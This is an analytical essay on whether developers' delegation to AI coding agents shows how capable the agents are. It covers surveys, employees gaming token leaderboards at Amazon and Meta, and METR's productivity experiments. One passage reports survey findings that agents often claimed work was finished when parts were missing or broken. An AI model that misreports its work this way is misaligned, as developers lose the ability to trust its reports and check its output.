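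With real tasks, which would not fall into three neat groups, the share still changes fastest where many tasks have similar break-even points. Suppose those points follow a bell curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 then lifts the share from 16% to 50%. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds only about two percentage points, because few tasks have break-even points in that range. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 also adds about two, because the developer already delegates nearly everything. If the break-even points were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share would rise at a steady rate.

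When *p* rises by one percentage point, the developer saves an extra 1% of the time on each task she already delegates, so the increase in her total savings is proportional to the share she delegates. A one-point rise saves her another 0.2% of her time at a share of 20%, and 0.8% at a share of 80%. In the table, raising *p* from 0.70 to 0.79 saves her another 7.2% of her time, but the share doesn't change. Further improvements therefore save her the most time when the share is already high and has little or no room to rise.

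This may help explain why Karpathy felt that agents "basically didn't work" until December. A developer whose tasks mostly have a break-even point of 0.6 gets little from an agent at 0.55 and starts using it constantly at 0.65. She could reasonably describe that as a sudden change in the agent, although the agent had been improving steadily and her use of it jumped because it passed her break-even point.

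### Reasons for working without an agent

The rule assumes that developers care only about saving time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers why they sometimes choose to work without an agent. The study, published in November 2026, covers 203 people who were using coding agents that August and September. The researchers recruited them through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, including incomplete, duplicate and implausibly quick ones. Half of the remaining respondents used agents daily, and the median respondent had used them for a year.

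Respondents could give more than one reason for not delegating. The most common, at 59%, was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Both answers fit the rule, but neither shows which part of it kept people from delegating. They could decide to delegate if the agent took less effort to instruct or if it failed less often.

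The second most common reason, at 51%, was wanting to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill. If a two-hour task would teach a developer something worth an hour of her time, doing it herself takes a net one hour. With half an hour of instructing and checking, the break-even reliability rises from 0.25 to 0.5. She may therefore keep tasks while she is new to a project and delegate more of them as she learns it, so the share she delegates rises because of her own learning.

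Wu and colleagues surveyed only active users to get these percentages. People who had given up on agents or never tried them might give very different reasons.

Respondents to the study also rated how independently they let agents work on each of 11 activities, on a scale from 1 to 5. Testing got a 4 or 5 from 53% of respondents, and planning from 34%. But differences between activities explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained about 28%. The remaining 70% includes measurement error. If developers granted autonomy mainly according to how reliable agents are, the type of activity should matter more, since agents are presumably more reliable at some activities than others. Some of the variation between developers could still reflect reliability, because they used different agents on different code.

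In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) studied whether developers think AI should do a task, setting aside whether it can. They analysed written answers from 448 developers about where they did and did not want AI involved. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on it. Those who identified with a task were less likely to let AI make the decisions, and those who found it demanding were more likely to. Developers with more tolerance for risk or more experience with AI also tended to accept more autonomy from it.

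Two developers with the same agent and the same tasks could therefore delegate quite different shares of their work, and one developer's share could rise because she had become busier. However, the questions were about what people wanted over the next one to three years, and someone who says she would never let AI design a system may do so under a deadline.

*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), an earlier survey of 860 Microsoft developers by four of the same researchers, found that developers consistently wanted AI to take over overhead but refused to give up craft. Anthropic's interviewees similarly kept design for themselves. The Microsoft researchers call this pattern "bounded delegation" and expect it to last. If it does, the share of work developers delegate will level off below 100% however good agents become. That seems doubtful for code itself, since Cherny was already reporting "pretty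 much 100%" for his team in January, but it may hold for the rest of a developer's job.

### Pressure, targets and leaderboards

Some developers delegate because their employers want them to. A respondent in Wu and colleagues' study said the AI created more work than it saved, because it added so many lines per change, then said, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." This person might delegate a large share of their work, but that would be little evidence of the agent's reliability.

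Amazon is the best-documented case. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which cites Financial Times reporting, the company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Early in 2026 it also began tracking employees' token use on internal leaderboards. Some employees responded by having agents automate unnecessary tasks. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, adds that Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were monitoring the counts anyway.

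Amazon closed the leaderboard, Kirorank, in May, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) in Fortune. The company said it did so because the leaderboard had achieved its purpose of getting people to use AI. Employees who spoke to the technology news site 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted that they had cheated, one after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

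The practice also occurred outside Amazon. An engineer at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" for the company's roughly 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies were deliberately wasting tokens to reach usage figures they treated as targets. Roytburg connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

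How much this distorts a delegation share depends on the unit. If a developer who gives agents four of her ten tasks also has them do ten pointless ones to climb a leaderboard, her share by tasks rises from 40% to 70% (14 out of 20), although she still does six real tasks by hand. Her share by tokens also rises, but her share of merged code stays the same if she merges none of the results. Series based on merged code, such as DX's, are therefore harder to inflate in this way, but a company that set targets for merged AI code would encourage people to pad that instead.

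None of these reports gives the fraction of usage that was padding, so they can't be used to correct anyone's figures. Pressure also doesn't always make the share less informative about what agents can do. Gil Luria, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, said that most people will not change how they work without an incentive. If developers have been underestimating agents, a push from management could bring their delegation closer to what it would be if they followed the rule, though the share would then have risen without any improvement in the agents.

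Amazon is now more cautious about usage figures but has not abandoned them. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's engineers, Terkowitz (2026) calls metrics such as token use "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs. He also writes that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", which he attributes partly to rising productivity on the teams that have embraced AI the most. Osmonbekov reports that Terkowitz encourages managers to check whether the output of a team's heaviest users has grown accordingly.

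This correlation across teams supports the view that usage tracks usefulness, because it suggests that teams which use AI more also get more done. But strong teams may also be quicker to adopt new tools. And since the teams had access to much the same models at the same time, the correlation doesn't show whether better agents caused usage to rise from one quarter to the next.

Pressure to produce can also lead developers to delegate work and leave other people to deal with the failures. Osmonbekov quotes Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, on "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that create more work for the colleagues who have to review them. This can greatly affect the decision to delegate. Suppose a task takes 10 hours by hand and 3 hours to delegate, and the agent succeeds 70% of the time. Delegating saves 4 hours on average if the developer catches every failure and redoes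 the task by hand. If she instead misses one failure in five, and each missed failure takes 100 hours to fix later, 6% of tasks will need those repairs, which adds an average of 6 hours per task. Delegating then loses her 1.4 hours per task if she makes the repairs herself, but saves her 4.6 hours if her colleagues make them, so she has good reason to keep delegating only in the second case.

### How well developers know the agent's reliability

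A developer can't observe *p* directly, so she acts on an estimate, which can change while the agent stays the same. In the example with three groups of tasks, suppose the agent's true reliability stays at 0.7. If she believes it is 0.5, she delegates 20% of her tasks. If a colleague persuades her that it is 0.7, she delegates 80%. The time she saves rises from 8% to 14%, entirely because she corrected her estimate.

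Some evidence suggests that people are slow to adjust how much they delegate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had used it 750 times. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust. It could also be a selection effect, since people for whom the tool works poorly are unlikely to use it 750 times. And because Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the change may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences.

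Anthropic also found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, whereas a measure that depended only on the models' capability should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, much as Brockman did when he spoke of an "overhang". Both companies would like people to use their agents more, but better models alone don't easily explain the smooth growth. More ambitious projects, improvements to Claude Code and growing trust could all have contributed.

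Patwardhan and colleagues also note that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread after their invention, because laws, habits and procedures had to change as well. They therefore regard usage as a lagging indicator of what AI can do and prefer to test capability directly. A lag of some months would matter little when comparing 2023 with 2026, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what happened in a single December, because some of the developers who switched that month may have been catching up with models released in the summer or autumn.

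People can also overestimate an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents said that agents often reported work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A developer who misses failures will overestimate *p* and delegate too much. People also cannot always tell when AI is saving them time. METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them faster.

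Wu and colleagues also found that knowing about an agent's failures doesn't necessarily make people more careful. They asked how often respondents approved actions, such as deleting files or running commands, without looking closely. Among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Approving a single action is a smaller decision than delegating a task, and doing so without a close look may be sensible when the action is harmless. Still, if trust closely followed evidence of reliability, we would expect people who knew of problems to do this less often.

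### Whether tasks and costs stay the same

The time it takes to delegate a task, *a*, matters as much as the agent's reliability, because the rule depends on the ratio of *a* to *H*. In the same example, cutting *a* by a fifth lowers the break-even points from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.24, 0.48 and 0.64. With reliability still at 0.5, the developer now delegates 80% of her tasks instead of 20%, the same increase as when reliability rises to 0.7. She saves 6.4% of her time, less than half of what the rise in reliability would have saved her.

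A better harness could produce such a cut, but so could less careful checking by developers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Some of the growth in delegation may therefore come from developers lowering their review standards, in which case the delegated share rises as the quality of the accepted work falls.

The agent's price also affects whether delegating is worthwhile, and it can be converted into time. If a developer's time is worth $80 an hour, $20 of tokens is equivalent to 15 minutes of her work. For a task that takes her an hour by hand and 15 minutes to instruct and check, including that price raises the break-even reliability from 0.25 to 0.5. If the price then falls to $4, the break-even reliability drops to 0.3, and she may begin to delegate such tasks to the same agent. When her employer pays,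 she has no reason to consider the price. Osmonbekov mentions an unnamed company that accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month because it had not limited its employees' usage.

Subscriptions often come with usage limits, which restrict how much developers can delegate. Wu and colleagues found that only 9% of respondents said cost and limits did not affect how they used agents, and 39% often hit a limit before they had finished a task. A developer who faces such limits saves her quota for the tasks where the agent helps most and does the others by hand. If the provider doubles the quota, the share of work she delegates goes up the same day, even though the agent has not changed.

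Wu and colleagues also asked what would make people give agents more autonomy. About two-thirds of the 175 answers mentioned reliability, but 59% asked for limits on what the agent can access, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its changes. Being able to undo changes makes failures easier to recover from, so developers may delegate more even if the agent fails just as often.

People with agents also take on work they would otherwise have skipped, which changes the total used to calculate the share of delegated work.

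In February 2026, Brockman said that when OpenAI's staff had not yet switched to agents, something other than the model was usually holding them back. As president of the company that makes the model, he has an obvious reason to blame something else, but his remark fits what developers told Wu and colleagues about cost, limits and wanting to understand their own code. If he was right, delegation at OpenAI could have kept rising that spring even without new models.

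## Randomised experiments on speed, and why developers began to avoid them

A company's logs can show how long delegated tasks took, but not how long the same tasks would have taken by hand. Comparing delegated tasks with the ones developers kept doesn't help, because developers choose which tasks to delegate. If a developer gives agents the jobs that need about an hour and keeps the ones that need four, the delegated tasks in her log will take about a quarter as long as the others, even if the agents save her no time.

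A randomised experiment removes that choice. The developer lists her tasks first, and a coin flip decides for each one whether she may use AI. With enough tasks, the two groups contain much the same mix of easy and hard work, so a difference in their average times comes from the permission to use AI. This measures speed uplift directly, unlike a delegation share. METR has run two such experiments with experienced developers. In the first, AI slowed them down. In the second, so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR no longer trusts the result.

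### The early-2025 experiment

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers between February and June 2025. They knew their code very well, having contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks of their own, mostly bugs and new features, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

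Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI made programmers faster, by as much as 56%. But the experiment that found the 56% speedup asked people to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the text models learn from. Other researchers had used real work but counted lines of code or pull requests, which can go up without more getting done. METR's developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one task into three.

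Before each coin flip, the developer also forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it. Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty, with the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where *T* is the time the task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random error. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The adjustment mattered, because by chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. Their raw average time was 34% higher than that of the other tasks, but after the adjustment the difference was 19%.

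A task that would have taken two hours without AI therefore took about 2 hours 23 minutes when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the experiment they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would mean the two-hour task took 1 hour 36 minutes, about 47 minutes less than it did. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

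The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they were wrong about whether AI would shorten the tasks.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw everything away and solved it by hand. Under the break-even rule, delegating was unusually hard to justify for these developers, because they knew the code so well that *H*, the time by hand, was short, and because the AI of the day failed often. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed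 the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so a slowdown is fairly well established for these developers and projects, but much less certain for other people. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, models repeats of the experiment under somewhat different conditions. It assumes that results would vary about as much as they do between medical or economic trials of the same treatment. Under that assumption, the probability that AI slowed developers down on average was only 71% to 79%. This range depends on the borrowed assumption, because a single experiment can't show how much results vary between experiments. With a much vaguer assumption, the probability was about 66%. The reanalysis is still a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to programmers in general, even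 those working in early 2025.

### Choosing a tool that slows you down

The developers were free to ignore the AI whenever it was allowed. Someone who only wants to finish quickly, and who knows when AI helps, can't be slower on average for having the option, because she would skip it whenever it didn't help. The slowdown means that the developers misjudged the AI, wanted something besides speed, or both. Either way, it contradicts the assumptions that people delegate to come out ahead and that they judge the agent accurately, which are needed to infer capability from delegation.

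The developers used AI on about 84% of the AI-allowed tasks for which METR had labelled a usable recording. A company that counted tasks involving AI would have reported this as a success, even though its developers were taking longer to finish their work.

The 84% measures AI's involvement rather than delegation to it. The developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and three-quarters of them said they read every line the AI wrote. Several also said that being in an experiment sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive, though the slowdown was similar among those who reported using it as they normally would. So the experiment shows that experienced people can use AI for most of their work, over dozens of hours, without noticing that it slows them down, but not that they will hand over whole tasks when doing so slows them down.

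After the experiment, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed can fully explain this. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, although another noticed no difference. A developer may sensibly prefer 2 hours 23 minutes of easy work to two hours of hard work. Her heavy use of AI would then be good evidence that AI helps her, but not by making her faster.

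### The second experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. By then many open-source developers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so this experiment comes closer to testing delegation. It covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first experiment, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

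In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they considered them unreliable.

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
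| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Speed uplift in the table is 1 divided by the relative time, so an 18% cut in time makes a developer 1.22 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect or even a small slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a post on a software developer's blog, complains that people were citing the result as an "18% productivity boost". That figure comes only from the ten returning developers, and METR doesn't regard it as a reliable estimate even for them.

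The new recruits' estimated gain from AI was smaller than the returning developers', which is a little odd. Becker and colleagues had partly attributed the original slowdown to large, old projects and the developers' deep knowledge of them, which would suggest that the new recruits, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects, should have gained more. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The two groups may also differ in who agreed to take part.

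### How the missing people and tasks distort the result

Some developers refused to join or to continue because they did not want to do half their work without AI. If 70 out of 100 developers save 5% of their time with AI and the other 30 save 40%, the average saving is 15.5%. If 20 of those 30 refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 80 developers falls to 9.4%. The experiment then understates how much time AI saves developers as a whole.

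Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose one of them has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves her 10% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four, or 36% overall. If she submits only the six, METR measures a saving of 10%.

One participant told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR thinks this selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But tasks like his are long, so a few of them can account for a lot of the work. If they made up a fifth of the hours a developer's work would take by hand, and AI saved 4% on the rest, the true saving would be 21%.

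In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first experiment also admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. They left out large, open-ended projects too, because these were hard to describe as neat tasks, and suspect that AI might have helped more with those. METR had also asked for tasks of two hours or less. The 19% slowdown may therefore have been smaller, or absent, across all of these developers' work.

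METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both kinds of avoidance more common. Suppose a developer values her time at $80 an hour, and a task takes her three hours longer without AI. At the old rate, METR would pay her $450 for the extra three hours, $210 more than they are worth to her. At the new rate, she would get $150 and be $90 worse off. She now has a reason to hold back the tasks where AI saves her the most time, which lowers the measured saving again. METR believes that higher expectations of AI explain most of the increase in avoidance, but the pay and the tools changed between the same two experiments, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

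Other developers submitted their tasks but were less likely to finish those randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take two hours by hand and half take ten, and AI halves both times. Her tasks average six hours without AI and three with it. If she abandons the ten-hour tasks when she has to do them by hand, the average without AI drops to two hours, and a true saving of 50% would look like a slowdown of 50%. Adjusting for forecasts corrects this for tasks she expected to be long, but not for tasks that turned out to be longer than she expected. In the first experiment, developers left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it, and those who finished all their tasks were still slower with AI.

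Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. A developer can work on one task while an agent works on another. Suppose two tasks would take her two hours each by hand, and with agents she finishes both in the same two hours. She has doubled her speed, but if she logs two hours for each task, the data will show no gain. If she logs only the minutes she spent writing instructions and leaves out the time she spent checking, the data will exaggerate the gain. METR calls these timings unreliable and doesn't say whether they overstate or understate the gain.

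Some developers said that with AI they wrote more tests or documentation, or took on different kinds of work. Time per task cannot measure either change. METR has since distinguished between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks, and uplift in the value of the work.

Most of these distortions make AI look less helpful than it is, which is why METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. But that conclusion also assumes that the missing developers and tasks are ones where AI actually saves more time, not just ones where people believe it does. The first experiment is a reason not to take this for granted. If the people who refused were mainly those who overrate AI, losing them would not bias the estimate downward and could bias it upward.

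An independent reanalysis of METR's published data estimated a time saving of 6% across all the tasks. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the others. So the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's reading. The support is weak, because the analyst tried several ways of dividing the tasks and preferred one that gave a large difference.

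Time savings also varied between developers, up to an estimated 25% for the person who gained most. The analyst made a deliberately generous guess that half of all the work was missing and that it resembled the best results in the data, which gave an overall saving of about 20%. That figure would still be too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, and too high if people held back tasks mostly because they disliked manual work.

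### Whether refusal is itself evidence

The refusals spoiled the experiment, but they may be evidence of something the timings don't measure. Developers who refused gave up $50 an hour from METR for work they had chosen themselves. Refusals also became more common as agents spread. Nobody objected to losing AI when METR recruited for the first experiment, and only one developer said afterwards that he would probably not take part again for that reason. People presumably liked easy work just as much in early 2025 as they did later that year, so that preference can't explain the change unless the tools had become more comfortable to use.

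But developers also liked AI in the first experiment, in the spring, when it was slowing them down. Most of them kept using Cursor, and they believed it saved them a fifth of their time. Some of the refusals in the autumn could have come from the same kind of mistake.

The developers' comments to METR suggest that both comfort and speed mattered. One cited enjoyment rather than speed as the reason for being reluctant to return: "I really like using AI!" Another compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is both faster and less tiring. The developer with the 20-hour tasks was clearly talking about time, though his figures are his own estimates.

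The blog post that objected to the "18%" also offers a less flattering explanation, that developers have become so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. This reliance can grow even if the agent stays the same. Someone who needed four hours for a task a year ago may now need five because she is out of practice. If she takes four hours with an agent, AI now saves her 20% of her time, but only because she has become slower without it. Becker and colleagues had already warned that fading skills could produce an apparent speedup.

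Refusal is still some evidence that an agent is useful. Less tiring work is a real benefit, so a developer who turns down money to keep her agent is probably better off with it. But her refusal doesn't measure how much time the agent saves her, and it doesn't independently confirm what her delegation share suggests. A developer who delegates 80% of her tasks and also refuses to work without agents is basing both choices on the same opinion of them, so if that opinion is wrong, both choices will mislead in the same direction.

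METR thinks developers probably gained more speed from AI in early 2026 than they had a year earlier. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants, and describes its data as very weak evidence of the size of the increase. This conclusion seems right, because the estimates moved toward a speedup and most of the known distortions would hide a speedup rather than create one. The experiment is much less useful for assessing the claim about December 2025, because the people most likely to have gone from 20% to 80% were also the least willing to take part.

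### Experiments that people will still join

METR listed several ways to continue, the most direct of which is to run shorter experiments at higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI on half her work for months might give it up for a week at a good rate, and she would have less reason to hold back her best tasks. This would cost more, and it would not help with developers who are out of practice at working without AI.

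Another option is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person works either with AI or without it throughout. Nobody could then hold back a task for fear that it would be assigned to no AI. But people assigned to no AI would lose it completely, so more would refuse to join. The experiment would also need far more people to get a clear answer, because developers differ greatly in speed for reasons unrelated to AI and each person would provide only one random assignment. METR's second experiment would have had 57 random assignments instead of more than 800.

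A recent experiment outside software development avoided the first of these problems by recruiting people who had not yet started using agents. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026), Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months from March. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers.

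Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than those who hadn't, and an LLM judge (a language model used to grade papers) rated their work more highly. Random assignment did not confirm that agents help researchers publish more. Part of the difference between users and non-users may arise because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner.

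The two comparisons are not equivalent, though. Free access changed habits only modestly. For example, 42% of those who received it used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Regular use of coding agents among the researchers surveyed rose from 20% to 40% between March and October, so the control group could have adopted them too. Papers can easily take longer than six months to finish. And people who had not adopted agents by March 2026 may be those with the least to gain from them, which would be the reverse of METR's problem.

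Other experiments compare ways of using AI, so nobody has to work without it. Chen and colleagues compared assistants that make suggestions with more autonomous agents. According to *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), they found that agents reduced the effort tasks required and completed some that users might not have managed alone, but that users had trouble understanding what the agents had done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) mentions a similar trade-off among students, who did better on their initial task with coding agents but understood the code less well. If this also happens to professionals, they may save time on one task but need extra time on the next, and an experiment that times each task separately would count the extra time against the later task, even though it resulted from using an agent on the earlier one.

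Researchers also measure such different things that their results are hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. They conclude that AI can help developers be productive, but that the evidence doesn't yet support any simple claim that holds across settings.

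METR's remaining options include questionnaires. In a survey it published in May, 349 technical workers reported a median 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. Questionnaires and usage data are easy to collect because nobody has to stop using AI, but without random assignment they can't separate the effect of AI from the habits and beliefs of the people who use it. Testing agents on their own keeps people's habits out of the result, but leaves out the time people spend instructing and checking the agents.

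The most promising option may be to give everyone the same task. Participants then have no tasks of their own to hold back, and the organizers can choose work long enough for agents to matter. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes a cheap version in which every participant uses AI. Researchers would estimate how long a task takes an unaided person, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then time an engineer who does it with the latest agent. The author estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks, each taking about an hour with AI, would cost roughly $10,000. The result would be only as accurate as the estimates of unaided time. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours by hand, the calculated uplift would be twice the true one, and the first experiment showed that both developers and experts can badly misjudge the difference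 AI makes.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that doesn't need the estimate. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had a strong model, which removes the usual reason to refuse to take part. METR counted only active human time, so the total excluded hours in which an agent worked alone.

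This is much better evidence of whether models have improved than a rise in delegation, because everyone did the same task and the participants did not choose their model. But the pilot covered only one task, and success was unusually easy to measure because anyone can time a script. The pilot also can't show how either model compares with working by hand, because the ratio would be 1.8 whether people with Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as people without AI or only half as fast.

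## How far developers' own estimates can be trusted

Most figures about what AI does for programmers come from asking programmers. Some questions are about behaviour, such as how much of last month's code a developer delegated. Others are counterfactual, such as how long the same code would have taken her without AI. She may answer both badly, but her employer could check the first answer against its records and find, for example, that she delegated 60% of her code when she said 80%. It would have no record to check the second against, because she didn't write that code without AI.

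### Reports of what people did

An obvious weakness of developers' estimates is that they can depend on memory. In its August 2025 questionnaire, Anthropic asked staff what percentage of their work had "involved Claude/other AI tools 12 months ago". To answer, an engineer had to recall an ordinary week in the summer of 2024, before Claude Code existed, and decide whether pasting an error message into a chatbot counted as involvement. If she remembered the change since then as dramatic, she may have underestimated the old figure without noticing.

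The form offered bands of 20 percentage points. An engineer whose share rose from 22% to 38% would tick the same band both times, while one whose share rose from 38% to 42% would move up a band. That 4-point rise would count as 20 points if the analyst replaced each band with its midpoint. These errors partly cancel in an average over many people, but not in one person's estimate. If Karpathy rounded to the nearest ten, his move from 20% to 80% could have been from 25% to 75%, a threefold increase, or from 15% to 85%, a nearly sixfold one.

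Staff also had to give their names, which pushes answers toward what their employer wants to hear. Amazon's staff had a reason to exaggerate their use of AI while the leaderboard was up, whereas someone at a company that discourages AI has a reason to understate it.

Company records could catch many of these errors. Agents leave transcripts, and code repositories keep a history of who merged what and when, so a company that knows its respondents' names could compare each answer with that person's record. The survey and the records would have to use the same unit. For the developer who gave agents 80% of her tasks, the repository would show that agents wrote 90% of her lines, and both figures would be correct. Records are also less useful for measuring full delegation. If she merged a long change 20 seconds after it arrived, she can't have read it carefully, but a gap of two hours could mean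 that she studied it or that she was doing something else.

Anthropic reported its staff's answers alongside an analysis of their Claude Code tasks. Averages from two such sources can agree even when individuals misremember their own use, because some people's overestimates can offset others' underestimates. In its April 2026 survey, the company linked people's answers to their own sessions. But it had asked them what AI could do, and logs of what they did with AI can't confirm or refute that opinion.

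### Estimates of life without AI

A log can show that a task took two hours with an agent, but to calculate the uplift, someone has to estimate how long the task would have taken without it. Any error in that estimate carries over into the result. If the task would have taken three hours, the agent made the developer 1.5 times as fast, but if she guesses four, she reports that it made her twice as fast. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code to estimate time savings of about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Its author treats these as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

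Vague wording also affects answers to counterfactual questions more. "Without AI" could mean without agents or without any model. A developer may imagine doing everything she did last month by hand, or only the work she would still have done without AI. Few people also have a recent memory of working without AI to compare with. The respondents to METR's 2026 survey had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, so many of them were comparing that spring with how they had worked in 2024.

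METR knows of only one study that both surveyed and timed the same developers, its own early-2025 experiment. The developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Surveys in general have reported larger gains than experiments have, but some of that gap could come from better AI rather than exaggeration, because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later.

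### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR ran one of the more detailed surveys of this kind between February and April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average but using agents for only seven months, and half regularly used Claude Code.

METR found most of these people through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, its own staff and their professional networks. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200. About 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their acquaintances.

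A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose METR emails 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 think AI multiplies the value of their work by 3 and 9,000 think it multiplies it by 1.2. If 11% of the first group and 1% of the second reply, METR gets 110 answers of 3x and 90 of 1.2x. The response rate is 2% and the median answer is 3x, although 90% of the people emailed would have answered 1.2x. METR suspects roughly this sort of bias, since people who finish a long survey about AI may have thought a lot about it or hold unusual views. Its second experiment had the opposite selection problem, because the developers with the highest hopes for AI did not take part (METR, 2026).

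METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The three questions about value approach the same quantity from different directions:

| What METR asked for | Answer that implies a value uplift of 2x |
|---|---|
| Months of work without AI needed to match the value of last month's work | 2 |
| Copies of the respondent, without AI, that the team would have to hire as a replacement | 2 |
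| Fraction of the value that the respondent would have produced without AI | ½ |

The medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, and the median for speed was 3x. METR had expected speed to come out higher than value. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an afternoon may have saved weeks, but the dashboard adds little value if it hardly matters to her project. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

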